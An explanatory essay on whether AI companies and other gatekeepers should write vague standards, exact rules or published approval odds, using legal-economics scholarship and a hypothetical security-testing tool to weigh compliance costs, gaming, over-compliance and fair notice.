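# Deliberate Ambiguity and Calibrated Guidance in AI Safety Rules

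## What does a gatekeeper choose between when it writes a rule?

Deliberate ambiguity means keeping a standard, or its application, unclear on purpose, usually to stop people from going right up to the limit of what is allowed. Any body that decides what others may do, such as a tax office, an app store, a bank supervisor and now an AI company, meets cases that its policy does not clearly settle. It can leave those cases unclear or try to settle them in advance with exact wording. It can also state how likely it is to allow a given case, which is calibrated guidance if the stated chance matches how often it allows such cases. The choice is awkward for AI companies because a defender looking for a hole in a network needs much the same help as an intruder.

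A hypothetical firm of four people wants to build a security-testing tool on an AI model. Customers would point the tool at their own websites, and it would try known kinds of attack and report which ones worked. The firm writes to the company that runs the model to ask whether it may build the tool.

The AI company could reply with a broad standard, such as "no malicious use". It could send an exact list that, for example, forbids writing new attack code but permits scanning for known flaws once the customer proves it owns the site. Or it could give odds, such as "we approve about eight in ten plans like yours".

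The standard is short and covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but it gives the firm little guidance. The firm knows it means no harm, but it can't tell from the standard whether a reviewer would see harm in a program that attacks websites. With the list, it can start work at once if its plan clearly falls on one side or the other, though it may be unclear whether a few lines of code written to confirm a flaw count as new attack code. The odds don't show whether this particular plan will be approved, but the firm can use them to budget. Suppose the tool costs $30,000 to build and will bring in $100,000 if the AI company approves it and nothing otherwise. If the chance of approval is eight in ten, the expected gain is 0.8 × $100,000 − $30,000, or $50,000, so the firm builds the tool. With only the standard, it might guess at any chance from two in ten, where it would lose $10,000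 on average, to nine in ten, where it would gain $60,000. Economists call known odds risk and unknown odds ambiguity, and Davis (2017), in *The Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, applied this distinction to law.

Anthropic and OpenAI both mix lists with standards when they decide who may use their models for security work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a scheme for security professionals whose work its filters interrupt. According to the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, it aims to answer applications within seven business days. Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems. A firm whose staff run the model for a customer and hand over a finished report can apply for separate permission. A firm that wants to sell a scanner built on the model, as the invented one does, finds that category marked "not open yet" and can only register its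 interest. Anthropic gives organizations without access a set of broad factors, such as the nature of the work and who it is ultimately for, but not their odds of approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access, from standard safeguards up to a version for authorized penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's agreement. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* ruled out "destructive or unauthorized testing" even for trusted users.

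### The words for the choice

The AI company in the story is a gatekeeper, a body that can allow or refuse a use, a product or a message. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the word in 1986 for third parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can "prevent misconduct by withholding support". *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, extends the term to the largest firms in the economy, which American regulators now require to police other businesses. Facebook, for example, must monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers. The balance of power is different here, because a company can replace an accountant who refuses to sign, but a developer shut out by a large platform may have nowhere comparable to go. A regulator that licenses or refuses products is also a gatekeeper, in a wider sense than Kraakman's, and faces the same decision about how much to reveal.

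Lawyers don't always mean the same things by "rule" and "standard". Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes them only by timing. The lawmaker fixes the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. To protect the water supply, for example, a legislature can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous. The difference is a matter of degree, since a partial list or a set of criteria supplies some of the content in advance.

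A company that vets plans before launch doesn't quite fit this scheme. It decides what its rule requires case by case, as with a standard, but the applicant gets the answer before acting. Lawyers call this an advance ruling. Kaplow notes that his analysis needs changes where a decision concerns future conduct, as with licenses.

Kaplow's definition also separates timing from precision. A rule can be more precise than a standard, though people tend to assume the opposite because whoever applies a standard may consider everything. In practice, that person rarely has time to do so. Tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax seemed appropriate, and a reviewer with two minutes for each application may apply the standard "no malicious use" by looking at little more than the applicant's name and the first paragraph of the plan.

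Whether a law works as a rule depends more on what people know in advance than on its wording. If everyone expects a court to rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, Kaplow treats the law as practically a rule, even though its text is still open-ended. Similarly, an AI company could keep "no malicious use" word for word and still make it much more rule-like by announcing how it has decided past cases. How much content to supply early depends on cost, which Kaplow (1992) had already analyzed in *Rules Versus Standards*.

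Odds are most useful for borderline cases, where informed people applying the same policy could reasonably disagree. The *Vagueness* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and divides these cases by whether any inquiry could settle them. It may be unclear at a glance whether a boy is obese, but calculating his body mass index may settle the question, so the case is borderline only relative to a method. No measurement can settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Gatekeepers face both kinds of case. A reviewer may hesitate over a security tool because the application omits how the tool checks ownership, and one more document will resolve the doubt. Or the reviewer may know everything about the tool and find that the meaning of "malicious" doesn't settle whether the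 word applies.

At that point a gatekeeper has a power that ordinary speakers lack. Nobody can make the word "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A gatekeeper can, for its own purposes, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does define a minor as anyone under eighteen, whatever the local law. So when a gatekeeper leaves a word vague it has often had the option of fixing it. (Strictly, philosophers reserve "ambiguity" for words with several distinct meanings, as when "child" means either a young person or somebody's offspring. What a gatekeeper cultivates under the name of deliberate ambiguity is mostly vagueness.)

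Suppose the AI company requires proof of ownership. A firm can pass by adding an ownership check, which makes its tool safer. It can also game the rule by leaving the tool unchanged and describing it as a teaching aid. Gaming means changing what the gatekeeper sees in order to pass, without reducing the harm the rule exists to prevent. Over-compliance is the opposite failure, in which people give up useful, permitted conduct for fear that the gatekeeper will find them in breach. The four-person firm over-complies if it reads "no malicious use", decides that confirming a flaw looks too much like an attack, and drops a feature that its customers need and the AI company would have accepted.

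### Vagueness and secrecy

A gatekeeper chooses how exact to make a test and, separately, how much of it to disclose. Arguments about deliberate ambiguity often confuse these choices. The IRS, the American tax agency, flags returns for audit using a numerical score called a DIF score, which is about as exact as a test can be but is kept hidden. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for choosing which returns to examine if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" enforcement. In an email the agency later released, *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), IRS counsel concluded that this provision covers DIF scores and that the agency would withhold them.

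The city of Rockford, Illinois, had the reverse arrangement, an imprecise ordinance that courts applied in public. It forbade people next to a school in session to make any noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its peace or good order, but did not say how loud was too loud. When a demonstrator named Richard Grayned challenged his conviction, the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), drew on published Illinois decisions about similar wording to conclude that the ordinance covered only actual or imminent disruption. The Court called the question close but upheld the ordinance. The published decisions had partly made up for the imprecise wording.

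A gatekeeper can end secrecy by publishing the test it already has, but it cannot end vagueness that way, because a vague norm may have no exact test behind it, only a growing number of decisions. AI platforms can easily combine secrecy and vagueness. The written policy is public and broad, while a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as allowed and not allowed, typically uses a numerical cut-off that users never see.

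### Where the uncertainty can sit

A firm that is unsure of an outcome may be facing several different kinds of uncertainty. Economic models of law enforcement since Gary Becker's in 1968 have often combined them into a single probability of liability. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) distinguishes four kinds.

Legal uncertainty is uncertainty about what the norm means. Their examples are phrases like "reasonable person" and "substantial". On an AI platform, the unclear word may be "authorization". Anthropic forbids its users to look for or exploit weaknesses in a system without the owner's authorization, and exempts security testing and tool development where the user owns the system or has the owner's permission. The invented firm's customers will tick a box to confirm that they own their websites, but many of those sites run on a hosting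 company's machines. It is therefore unclear who the owner is and whether a ticked box counts as authorization.

Factual uncertainty remains even when the rule is clear. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is exact, but the radar gun can err and so can the officer who reads it. AI platforms often detect violations with a classifier, which can also err. Anthropic warns users that its real-time safeguards may block outputs, and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. When the blocked work was permitted, the block is a false positive. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, would add a separate category for doubt about how law applies to known facts. A user whose classroom exercise is blocked can't tell whether the classifier mistook it for a live attack, which is an error of fact, or recognized it correctly and still put it in the wrong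 category, which is an error in applying the rule.

Detection uncertainty means that someone who breaks a rule, such as by parking illegally, may or may not be caught. Anthropic says that its safeguards team carries out detection and monitoring, but users cannot know how much the team catches. The chance of being caught may also differ between users. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data so that it can look for misuse, but some organizations with an exemption can take part without retention, which presumably leaves Anthropic less data to search.

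Sanction uncertainty concerns what happens after a finding of breach. Baker and Raskolnikov cite the American fine for insider trading, which can run from 100% to 300% of the gain. Anthropic's range is in a sense wider, since if it suspects a violation it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Termination would close a business whose only product runs on the model, whereas a warning would take it an afternoon to deal with.

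A gatekeeper that wants to keep cheats guessing can therefore choose what to keep them guessing about. A taxpayer who intends to pay what she owes has little use for the audit formula but a lot of use for a clear definition of income. Baker and Raskolnikov argue formally that the four kinds of uncertainty affect firms differently, and that the effects depend on how the regulator enforces.

### The case for each side

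The argument for vagueness is that exact rules are most useful to people who want to do the bare minimum. An honest firm needs to know only that its plan is acceptable, but a cheat can use a published list to find the minimum that will pass, then satisfy the wording and still do the harm. Kaplow observes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands, and Congress evidently had a similar concern when it let the IRS keep its audit standards secret. Exact rules also affect people who are not cheating. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) argue that a known standard produces "inefficient bunching", in which people in very different circumstances all do the same required minimum, and that uncertainty breaks up this bunching. Where a mistake could do grave harm to strangers, as with a tool for breaking into hospitals, it seems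 reasonable to ask honest people to accept some doubt.

The opposing argument is that a vague rule deters the wrong people. Someone who already means to break into hospitals will not worry about the meaning of "malicious", but the four-person firm will. In *Grayned*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that vague laws "may trap the innocent" and that unclear boundaries lead citizens to steer "far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would. It added that vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement, since officials end up making policy one case at a time. The Court was discussing public ordinances under the Constitution, which does not bind a private AI company in the same way, but the point about behavior doesn't depend on who wrote the rule. On this view, careful firms withdraw and bold ones apply, so a vague policy may leave the gatekeeper with a worse set of applicants than a clear list would.

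Both arguments rest on claims about what people do, which can be tested, though some of the evidence is hard to get. One test would compare where plans fall relative to the line before and after a gatekeeper publishes it, and how much harm those plans go on to cause. Harm has to be measured because plans that crowd the line may include real improvements, as when a firm adds a genuine ownership check in order to qualify. Another test would estimate how many acceptable plans people abandon under vague wording. Abandoned plans leave no file, so this requires surveys or comparisons between similar gatekeepers that disclose different amounts. Davis complained in 2017 that there was almost no empirical work on the causes and consequences of legal uncertainty, for lack of workable measures, and proposed building them from survey data. If twenty specialists all put the security tool's chances near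 80%, its makers face ordinary risk, but if the answers run from 20% to 90%, the odds themselves are uncertain, which is worse for the makers.

The choice also depends heavily on whether cheats can find the line anyway by submitting variants until one passes. If they can, a vague policy hides the line only from those who ask once and take the answer seriously. Published odds also need to be checked against the record. Of the plans given an eight in ten chance of approval, about eight in ten should have later won it, and this should still hold after applicants have read the odds and adjusted their applications.

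Even with complete evidence of this sort, a gatekeeper would still have to weigh the benefits against the harms. Suppose exact guidance lets through one more harmful tool for every ten useful ones it keeps from being blocked. Most people would accept that trade if the harmful tool were a nuisance scanner, but not if it could shut down a power grid.

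## When does the law favour exact rules over broad standards?

Lawmakers weigh the same trade-off when they decide how much of a law to spell out, and economists start by adding up the costs. In his 1992 article, Kaplow counted three: lawmakers have to write the law, people who want to obey it have to find out what it requires before they act, and officials may have to apply it to what people did. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker must work out in advance which conduct is harmful enough to forbid. A standard leaves that work until later, so it costs more for people to predict and for officials to apply.

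The lawmaker pays to write the law once, while the other two costs recur with each case. Suppose the AI company from the earlier example can pay $200,000 to research and draft an exact list of permitted security tools, or $10,000 for a short policy against malicious use. A developer can check a plan against the list for $500 of staff time, but needs $2,000 of legal advice to predict how reviewers will apply the policy. Reviewing each plan costs $100 of staff time under the list and $600 under the policy.

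| | Exact list | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, once | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Learning, per case | $500 | $2,000 |
| Applying, per case | $100 | $600 |
| Total for 10 cases | $206,000 | $36,000 |
| Total for 10,000 cases | $6.2 million | $26.01 million |

The list and the standard have the same total cost at 95 cases, and beyond that the list is cheaper. But the AI company pays only for writing and reviewing, and counting only those costs, the list doesn't break even until 380 cases. So a company that considers only its own budget will keep a standard for too long.

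In most areas of law, officials see only a small share of the conduct that a command covers. Even if reviewers looked at only one plan in a hundred, the list would still become cheaper after about 126 cases, because developers have to learn what applies to them whether or not anyone checks.

Some people won't pay to learn what the law requires, however. Kaplow observes that those with little to gain may simply give up the activity, those with a great deal to gain may go ahead without advice, and those in between are the most likely to seek it. Suppose a firm has a permitted feature worth $10,000 and, if it had to guess whether the feature was allowed, would wrongly drop it one time in ten. Guessing costs the firm $1,000 on average, so it will pay $500 to check a list but not $2,000 for advice on a standard. Under the standard it therefore guesses and spends nothing on compliance, although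 the standard costs it twice as much on average as the list would. For much the same reason, Kaplow warns against treating a large total bill for compliance as proof that a law is too detailed.

### Frequent cases, varied cases

The table's figures depend on one list covering all 10,000 plans. If the plans fell into 500 types, and each type needed its own $100,000 study, writing the list would cost $50 million and the total would be $56 million, more than double the cost of the standard. Frequent cases therefore favor rules only when the cases resemble one another. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, adds that the right answer can change over time. A manufacturer may reasonably leave out a safety device that is too expensive this year, but not once the price has fallen. A rule excusing the omission would then need rewriting, while a duty to install any precaution worth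 its cost would not. This problem is severe for AI companies, because a new model can make last year's list of dangerous requests out of date.

A standard can also take less work to apply over time. Korobkin gives the example of a law that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments. If one court finds an unheated apartment uninhabitable and later courts treat that decision as binding, the law now contains a small rule about heating, and nobody needs to argue the point again. Conversely, a speed limit takes more work to apply if judges keep excusing drivers for reasons nobody could have predicted. A private gatekeeper's standards become easier to apply in this way only if its reviewers follow earlier decisions.

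Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, questions whether lawmakers could ever do this calculation. Kaplow's model requires them to know the cost of legal advice, the chance of harm with and without it, and the cost of enforcement, among other things. A legislature that held hearings thorough enough to learn all this would have learned enough to write the rule. If it used rough guesses instead, it would have to decide whether guessing was good enough, and then how to make that decision. Posner also finds little sign that courts or legislatures reason this way. They mostly imitate earlier law. His objection is strongest where a lawmaker has no experience of the subject. A gatekeeper with a year of applications on file can at least count them, see how many are alike and time its reviewers, though it will know much less about plans that people never submitted.

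### How much detail, and when

Since precision and timing are separate choices, an AI company that has settled on a rule must still decide whether to draw one crude line or to distinguish forty kinds of scanner. Kaplow argues that detail is most worthwhile when harm varies a lot from case to case and people can easily find out which kind of case is theirs. His example is a complicated set of rules on routes for hazardous cargo, which most drivers can ignore because they never carry it, and which the few who carry it regularly have good reason to study. Detail takes more work when an official has to establish the facts, because the official must do so in every case, including the many where the extra distinctions changed nobody's behavior. Detail is also wasted if officials don't follow it. Developers have no reason to learn forty categories of scanner if reviewers assign tools to them more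 or less at random.

Kaplow mentions a further drawback of detailed rules when people report on themselves, as taxpayers do. Some will study the rule only to decide how to describe what they were going to do anyway. Applicants for a security tool also report on themselves when they fill in the application form, so they may use extra detail to learn what to write without changing what they build.

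### Lines in the wrong place

A rule made in advance will misjudge some cases, however detailed it is. It is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it allows harmful conduct. To illustrate under-inclusion, Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels at night. A neighbor can still play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep, even though he could easily shut the window or put on headphones. Korobkin's example of over-inclusion is a law that requires every manufacturer to fit a certain safety device, including those whose design makes it useless.

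How much these errors matter depends on the importance of the conduct they affect. A ban on leaving any litter in a park covers apple cores that would have rotted harmlessly, but carrying an apple core home is no great burden. Demanding proof of ownership for a scanner that only reads public pages would do little harm, but banning all code that exploits a flaw would do a lot, since defenders use such code to find out whether a flaw is real. Laws that single out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them raise the same problem.

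A judge applying a standard can in principle avoid both errors by asking whether this noise, at this hour, was unreasonable, but judges make mistakes, and some have their own agendas. Korobkin points out that a misapplied rule is easier to spot and correct on appeal than a misapplied standard. Anyone can see that 99 is less than 100, but it is hard to prove that a reviewer misjudged what was reasonable.

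When a rule draws the line in the wrong place, neighbors can also correct it by bargaining, as when the music lover pays the sleeper to wear earplugs. A clear rule helps by establishing who has to pay whom. But experiments show that people value a thing more once they believe it is theirs, so a sleeper with a clear right to quiet may ask for too much money. Very little of this applies to security tools, because the people whose websites a bad tool would attack are strangers to its makers, and nobody can negotiate with them in advance.

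### People who misjudge the line

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people calculate competently, and Korobkin's main contribution is to drop it. When psychologists gave people the same description of a lawsuit and asked some to play the plaintiff and others the defendant, each group thought the facts favored its own side. Drivers with this bias will tend to think their own speed "reasonable". Self-serving people may therefore cross an unclear line without feeling guilty, whereas economists had expected cautious people to stay well clear of it. Korobkin leaves open which tendency is stronger.

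Officials are also prone to hindsight bias. People who know that something happened overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand, so a judge who knows about an accident tends to find the precautions inadequate. An exact rule leaves less room for this bias because the judge only has to establish whether the specified facts were present. An AI company is likely to face the same problem when it decides whether to suspend a developer after a hospital break-in, but not when it vets a tool before launch, because there is no outcome yet.

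A rule also affects people who were never looking for a loophole. If most residents want to be good neighbours, a limit of 100 decibels defines good behaviour for them, and some will turn their music down. Others, who used to keep the volume low out of consideration, may now think 99 decibels is polite. Korobkin concludes that neither rules nor standards are better in general, and that lawmakers can only choose between them by weighing a list of factors, as they would when applying a standard.

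### What a regulator learns by waiting

Kaplow's model omits a possible benefit of standards to regulators. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a bank supervisor who wants banks to hold more capital but doesn't know what this would cost them. In their numerical example, extra capital at one bank is worth 0.50 to everybody else. It costs the bank either 0.10 or 1.00, and only the bank knows which. The supervisor thinks every possible share of low-cost banks is equally likely and must impose the same requirement on every bank.

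If the supervisor has to set a rule at the start, the best rule is to require nothing extra, because the expected cost per bank is 0.55, more than the benefit. The gain is then zero. Under a standard such as "take due care", the banks move first. Low-cost banks raise capital and high-cost banks don't, and the supervisor counts how many have raised it. If more than 55% have, every bank must, and otherwise none has to. A bank that guessed wrong pays 0.05 to change course. Even so, the standard yields an average gain of 0.076 per bank.

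This works only while adjustment costs are low. Once they exceed 0.10, all the banks make the same first choice, the supervisor learns nothing from it, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard. It also works best with many small banks, none of which can affect the count. A standard, unlike a rule, lets a single large bank misrepresent its costs, and the bank has a strong incentive to do so. If adjustment is expensive, it can hold too little capital at first, whatever its true costs, because it knows that the supervisor will not think a late correction worth the expense.

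By the same reasoning, an AI company with thousands of small developers could learn a lot from what they build under loosely worded rules, while a company that depends on three big customers might mostly see what those customers want it to see. Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, though, and don't consider people who evade a rule's wording. Their result therefore supports using standards to gather information, but it isn't evidence that standards stop people from cheating.

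### Fair notice

None of this gives an individual a right to a clear law. If a law affected only ten people a year, leaving them all to guess might be the better choice under Kaplow's analysis. American constitutional law gives them some protection through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which courts strike down laws that are too unclear to obey or to enforce evenly. One reason for the doctrine is the danger of arbitrary enforcement, which the U.S. Supreme Court raised in *Grayned*, the Rockford noise case. Another is that ordinary people must have a "reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited", as Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case explains. The Court upheld Rockford's ordinance partly because it read the ordinance as covering only willful disruption.

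Four months earlier the Court had struck down a vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). Justice Douglas wrote that the ordinance failed to give fair notice, criminalised normally innocent activities and left the police with "almost unfettered discretion". It covered, among others, people who strolled from place to place without any lawful purpose. Officers could find someone like that on almost any street, so in practice they decided whom the ordinance applied to.

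An older line of cases is less sympathetic to people who complain of unclear limits. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a company that traded in turpentine and rosin argued that the criminal part of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, was too vague to enforce, because it forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law is "full of instances" in which a man's fate depends on estimating a matter of degree as a jury will later estimate it. (The Court reversed the convictions anyway, because of faulty instructions to the jury.)

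*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a regulation that required drivers carrying dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A truckload of carbon bisulphide had exploded in the Holland Tunnel, injuring about sixty people. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead over three dissents. It saw nothing unfair in making a person who "deliberately goes perilously close" to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line. But the government still had to prove a knowing violation, for example by showing that the company knew of a safer practicable route and chose the tunnel anyway.

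The need for an exact rule depends partly on what lawful conduct lies close to the prohibited conduct. An evening walk was close to what Jacksonville's ordinance prohibited, and somebody out for a stroll has no reason to think he is near a crime. The trucking company knew what it was carrying. A firm that writes code to break into websites is more like the trucking company, and can hardly claim to be surprised that it needs to take care. But it may still be unable to tell which of two careful designs a reviewer will accept. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation partly because a business can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. That reasoning is considerably weaker if nobody answers the business's questions.

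The vagueness doctrine binds governments but not private platforms. An AI company may refuse a customer under a policy too vague for a city to enforce as a criminal law, and the customer has no constitutional claim, only the rights provided by the contract and ordinary legislation. Legislatures can fill some of the gap. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their content restrictions in clear and unambiguous language. If a legislature orders companies to block something, people can also challenge that order for vagueness. Otherwise, fair notice is only a moral argument against a private company, though the argument is stronger when the customer has no alternative provider.

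### Law as a forecast

Sixteen years before *Nash*, Holmes had described such estimates as predictions of what courts would do. In his lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897), he asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for morality but very much wants to stay out of prison. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", and he regarded making those prophecies as a lawyer's job.

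If a lawyer's advice is a forecast, it can be expressed as a probability. The $2,000 opinion in the example above is such a forecast, and each developer buys one separately from somebody who has seen only a few of the AI company's decisions. The company has seen all of its decisions, so it could use better records to publish the odds that applicants now pay lawyers to guess. This raises a problem for the proposal, because Holmes's bad man would find the published odds as useful as anyone else would.

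The best-known objection to Holmes, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart pressed in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is that a judge deciding a case can't be forecasting her own decision. She needs a reason to decide one way or the other. A reviewer at an AI company is in the same position. Even if she knows that the company approves 80% of similar plans, she still needs a reason to approve or reject the plan in front of her. If she approved it because of the figure, the figure would no longer be a forecast of anyone's judgment.

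## Does a vague rule keep people away from the line?

A driver who doesn't know whether the speed limit is 55 or 65 may keep to 50 to be safe. Supporters of deliberate ambiguity are counting on that reaction. But if the limit could be anything from 30 to 90, the same driver may decide that slowing down gives little protection and drive as fast as she likes. Economists showed in the 1980s that both reactions can be rational, and a small calculation is enough to tell when each one occurs.

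Suppose a developer is deciding how much care to take over a security tool, for example in checking who its customers are. Each unit of care costs c. After the launch, the gatekeeper decides how much care was necessary, and the developer pays a penalty S if it took less. A little more care saves the penalty only if the line turns out to lie in the small gap that the extra care has just covered. If x is the level of care, the developer should stop where

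c = S × f(x)

Here f(x) is the probability density of the line's position at x, which is the height at x of the curve showing where the line is likely to fall.

Suppose each unit of care costs $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000. If everyone knows the line is at 5 units, the developer takes exactly 5, because spending $5,000 is better than paying $10,000. Suppose instead that the line's position follows a bell curve centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has about a two in three chance of falling between 4 and 6. The developer then keeps adding care until the height of the curve drops to 0.1, at about 6.7 units. Greater uncertainty flattens the curve and changes this result.

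| Standard deviation of the line | Cheapest level of care | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known line) | 5 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 5% | 7.14 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% | 8.55 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 23% | 9.52 |
| 4 | 0 | 89% | 8.94 |

With a standard deviation of 4, the curve is so flat that even its highest point is just below 0.1. An extra unit of care never saves as much as it costs, so the developer takes none and hopes for a lenient reviewer. Slightly above a standard deviation of 3, the cheapest level of care drops abruptly from about 7 units to zero. Developers in this example either go well past the middle or take no care, so none falls just short of it.

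The size of the penalty matters as much as the amount of vagueness. If the penalty is 20, a developer facing the vaguest line in the table takes 9.7 units of care, nearly twice the 5 units that a known line would require. If the penalty is 6, a standard deviation of only 1 makes the developer give up, although it would have met a known line.

In the same calculation, vagueness breaks up the bunching that Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci described. With the penalty again at 10 and the standard deviation at 1, a firm that pays 0.5 for each unit of care takes 7 units, while a firm that pays 1.5 takes none. Both would have taken exactly 5 if they had known where the line was. This is an improvement if the firms that take no care are mostly harmless, but care may be expensive because a tool is powerful and its customers are hard to check.

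### How the penalty rises

A fixed penalty is the simplest case, but Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, also considered penalties that depend on the harm. One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. Under uncertainty, the railroad may escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its reason to spend money on spark arresters. But each improvement also makes a court less likely to find it careless, which strengthens that reason.

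If a careless railroad must pay for all the damage, either effect can be stronger. If it pays only for the damage beyond what a railroad just meeting the standard would have caused, then a railroad slightly over the line owes almost nothing. It has no reason to leave a margin, and Calfee and Craswell show that it will always take too little care. A platform that sends a warning for a slight breach and reserves termination for a serious one uses something like the second rule. It shouldn't count on vague wording to make developers cautious unless its penalties rise faster than the harm.

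Economists used to recommend setting the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, so that if one offender in four pays, each pays four times the harm. In the same analysis, Calfee and Craswell found that this is right when offenders pay only for the extra damage. When they pay for all of it, the correct multiplier is always smaller, and can be less than one, because vagueness already deters people and a large penalty would deter them too much.

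All of this assumes that people know how uncertain the line's position is, even though they don't know where it is. A developer applying to an AI company for the first time has to guess the bell curve too, so two equally sensible firms could read the same policy and end up at opposite ends of the table.

### Who bears the cost

A gatekeeper might accept some over-compliance if it mainly burdened people who meant to cheat. Baker and Raskolnikov worked out which kinds of uncertainty leave firms worse off. They assumed risk-neutral firms, which care only about average gains and losses, and found that even these firms are often not indifferent to vague law.

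Their example is a cattle feedlot that must avoid being a "significant" polluter and decides how much of its waste to capture. Suppose it captures half, and the regulator concentrates on the worst cases, so that a feedlot 20 percentage points short of the standard has a 20% chance of a penalty, one 40 points short has a 40% chance, and so on. If the regulator is certain to require half, the feedlot faces no risk of a penalty. If the regulator is equally likely to require 30% or 70%, the feedlot has an even chance of falling 20 points short, so its risk is 10%. If the possibilities are 10% and 90%, the risk is 20%.

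The average requirement is the same in all three cases. The feedlot loses from the spread in possible readings because a very strict reading makes it look like a serious offender, while a very lenient one brings no benefit beyond being left alone. Adjusting how much waste it captures recovers only a small part of the loss. Baker and Raskolnikov get the same result if enforcement is even-handed but the fine grows with the shortfall. They also get it for factual uncertainty, such as when the regulator misreads the level of a chemical in a soil sample.

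When the penalty is the same for every shortfall, however large, a vaguer rule can hurt a careful firm and help a careless one. Suppose a feedlot's required rate of waste capture is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, and a vaguer rule changes those figures to 10% and 90%. A feedlot that captures 75% of its waste always complies under the first rule but fails half the time under the vaguer one. A feedlot that captures only 20% always fails under the first rule but passes half the time under the vaguer one.

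Doubt about detection or about the size of the penalty has no such effect on risk-neutral firms. If inspectors are equally likely to visit 10% or 30% of feedlots, a firm's expected cost is the same as if it knew the rate was 20%. A fine that is equally likely to be $50,000 or $150,000 likewise costs the same on average as a fine of $100,000. In the published abstract, Baker and Raskolnikov limit the claim about detection to doubt that comes from variation in enforcement resources. The limit matters because when a regulator inspects careless firms more often, a firm's chance of detection depends on its conduct, and the average inspection rate is no longer enough to calculate its expected cost.

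They conclude that a government that favors uncertainty should be more willing to keep people uncertain about inspections and fines than about the law. In their view, the IRS has ignored this difference. It withheld its private letter rulings, which are advance rulings for individual taxpayers, until a long campaign of lawsuits forced it to release them, and it also resisted releasing its audit statistics.

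AI companies have small enforcement teams and many users, so they presumably pursue the worst cases first. If so, Baker and Raskolnikov's result counts against vague usage policies, at least in terms of developers' costs. But Baker and Raskolnikov studied how uncertainty affects firms, not how much pollution reaches the river. Imposing a cost on firms may be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm.

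### Applicants who ask first

The result reverses when firms must ask permission and the official is cautious. Suppose an agency rejects every plan that falls short of the standard and is more likely to approve a plan the further it exceeds the standard. A plan that only just meets the standard has no chance of approval, and one 20 points above it has a 20% chance. Baker and Raskolnikov say that former officials privately described this kind of caution to them, though they concede that it is hard to prove.

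A feedlot that proposes to capture half its waste has no chance of approval if the agency is certain to require half. If the agency is equally likely to require 30% or 70%, the feedlot has a 10% chance, and if the possibilities are 10% and 90%, it has a 20% chance. A lenient requirement helps the feedlot a lot, and a strict one does no harm because the agency would have refused it at 50% anyway. Applicants to a nervous AI company could therefore gain from a vague policy, as people with a weak case may gain from not knowing which judge they will get.

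Applicants could still benefit from knowing how a reviewer will read the rule. Baker and Raskolnikov compare a fixed, middling standard with one that might turn out strict or lenient. An applicant who knew beforehand which reading the reviewer would adopt could do even better, by offering more care for a strict reviewer and saving money with a lenient one. The applicant benefits from the chance of leniency, and an agency could publish its reading without removing that chance.

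### The argument over tax

Tax lawyers have debated deliberate uncertainty most directly. Several scholars of tax compliance have suggested that unclear law may lead people to report more tax, since a company that isn't sure where the legal limit is may keep some distance from it.

Osofsky (2011), in *The Case Against Strategic Tax Law Uncertainty*, advised against relying on strategic uncertainty. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, she accepts that the idea has strong economic appeal but argues that basic features of the tax system make it hard to put into practice. She also argues that it might have perverse effects on what taxpayers report, and so lower revenue.

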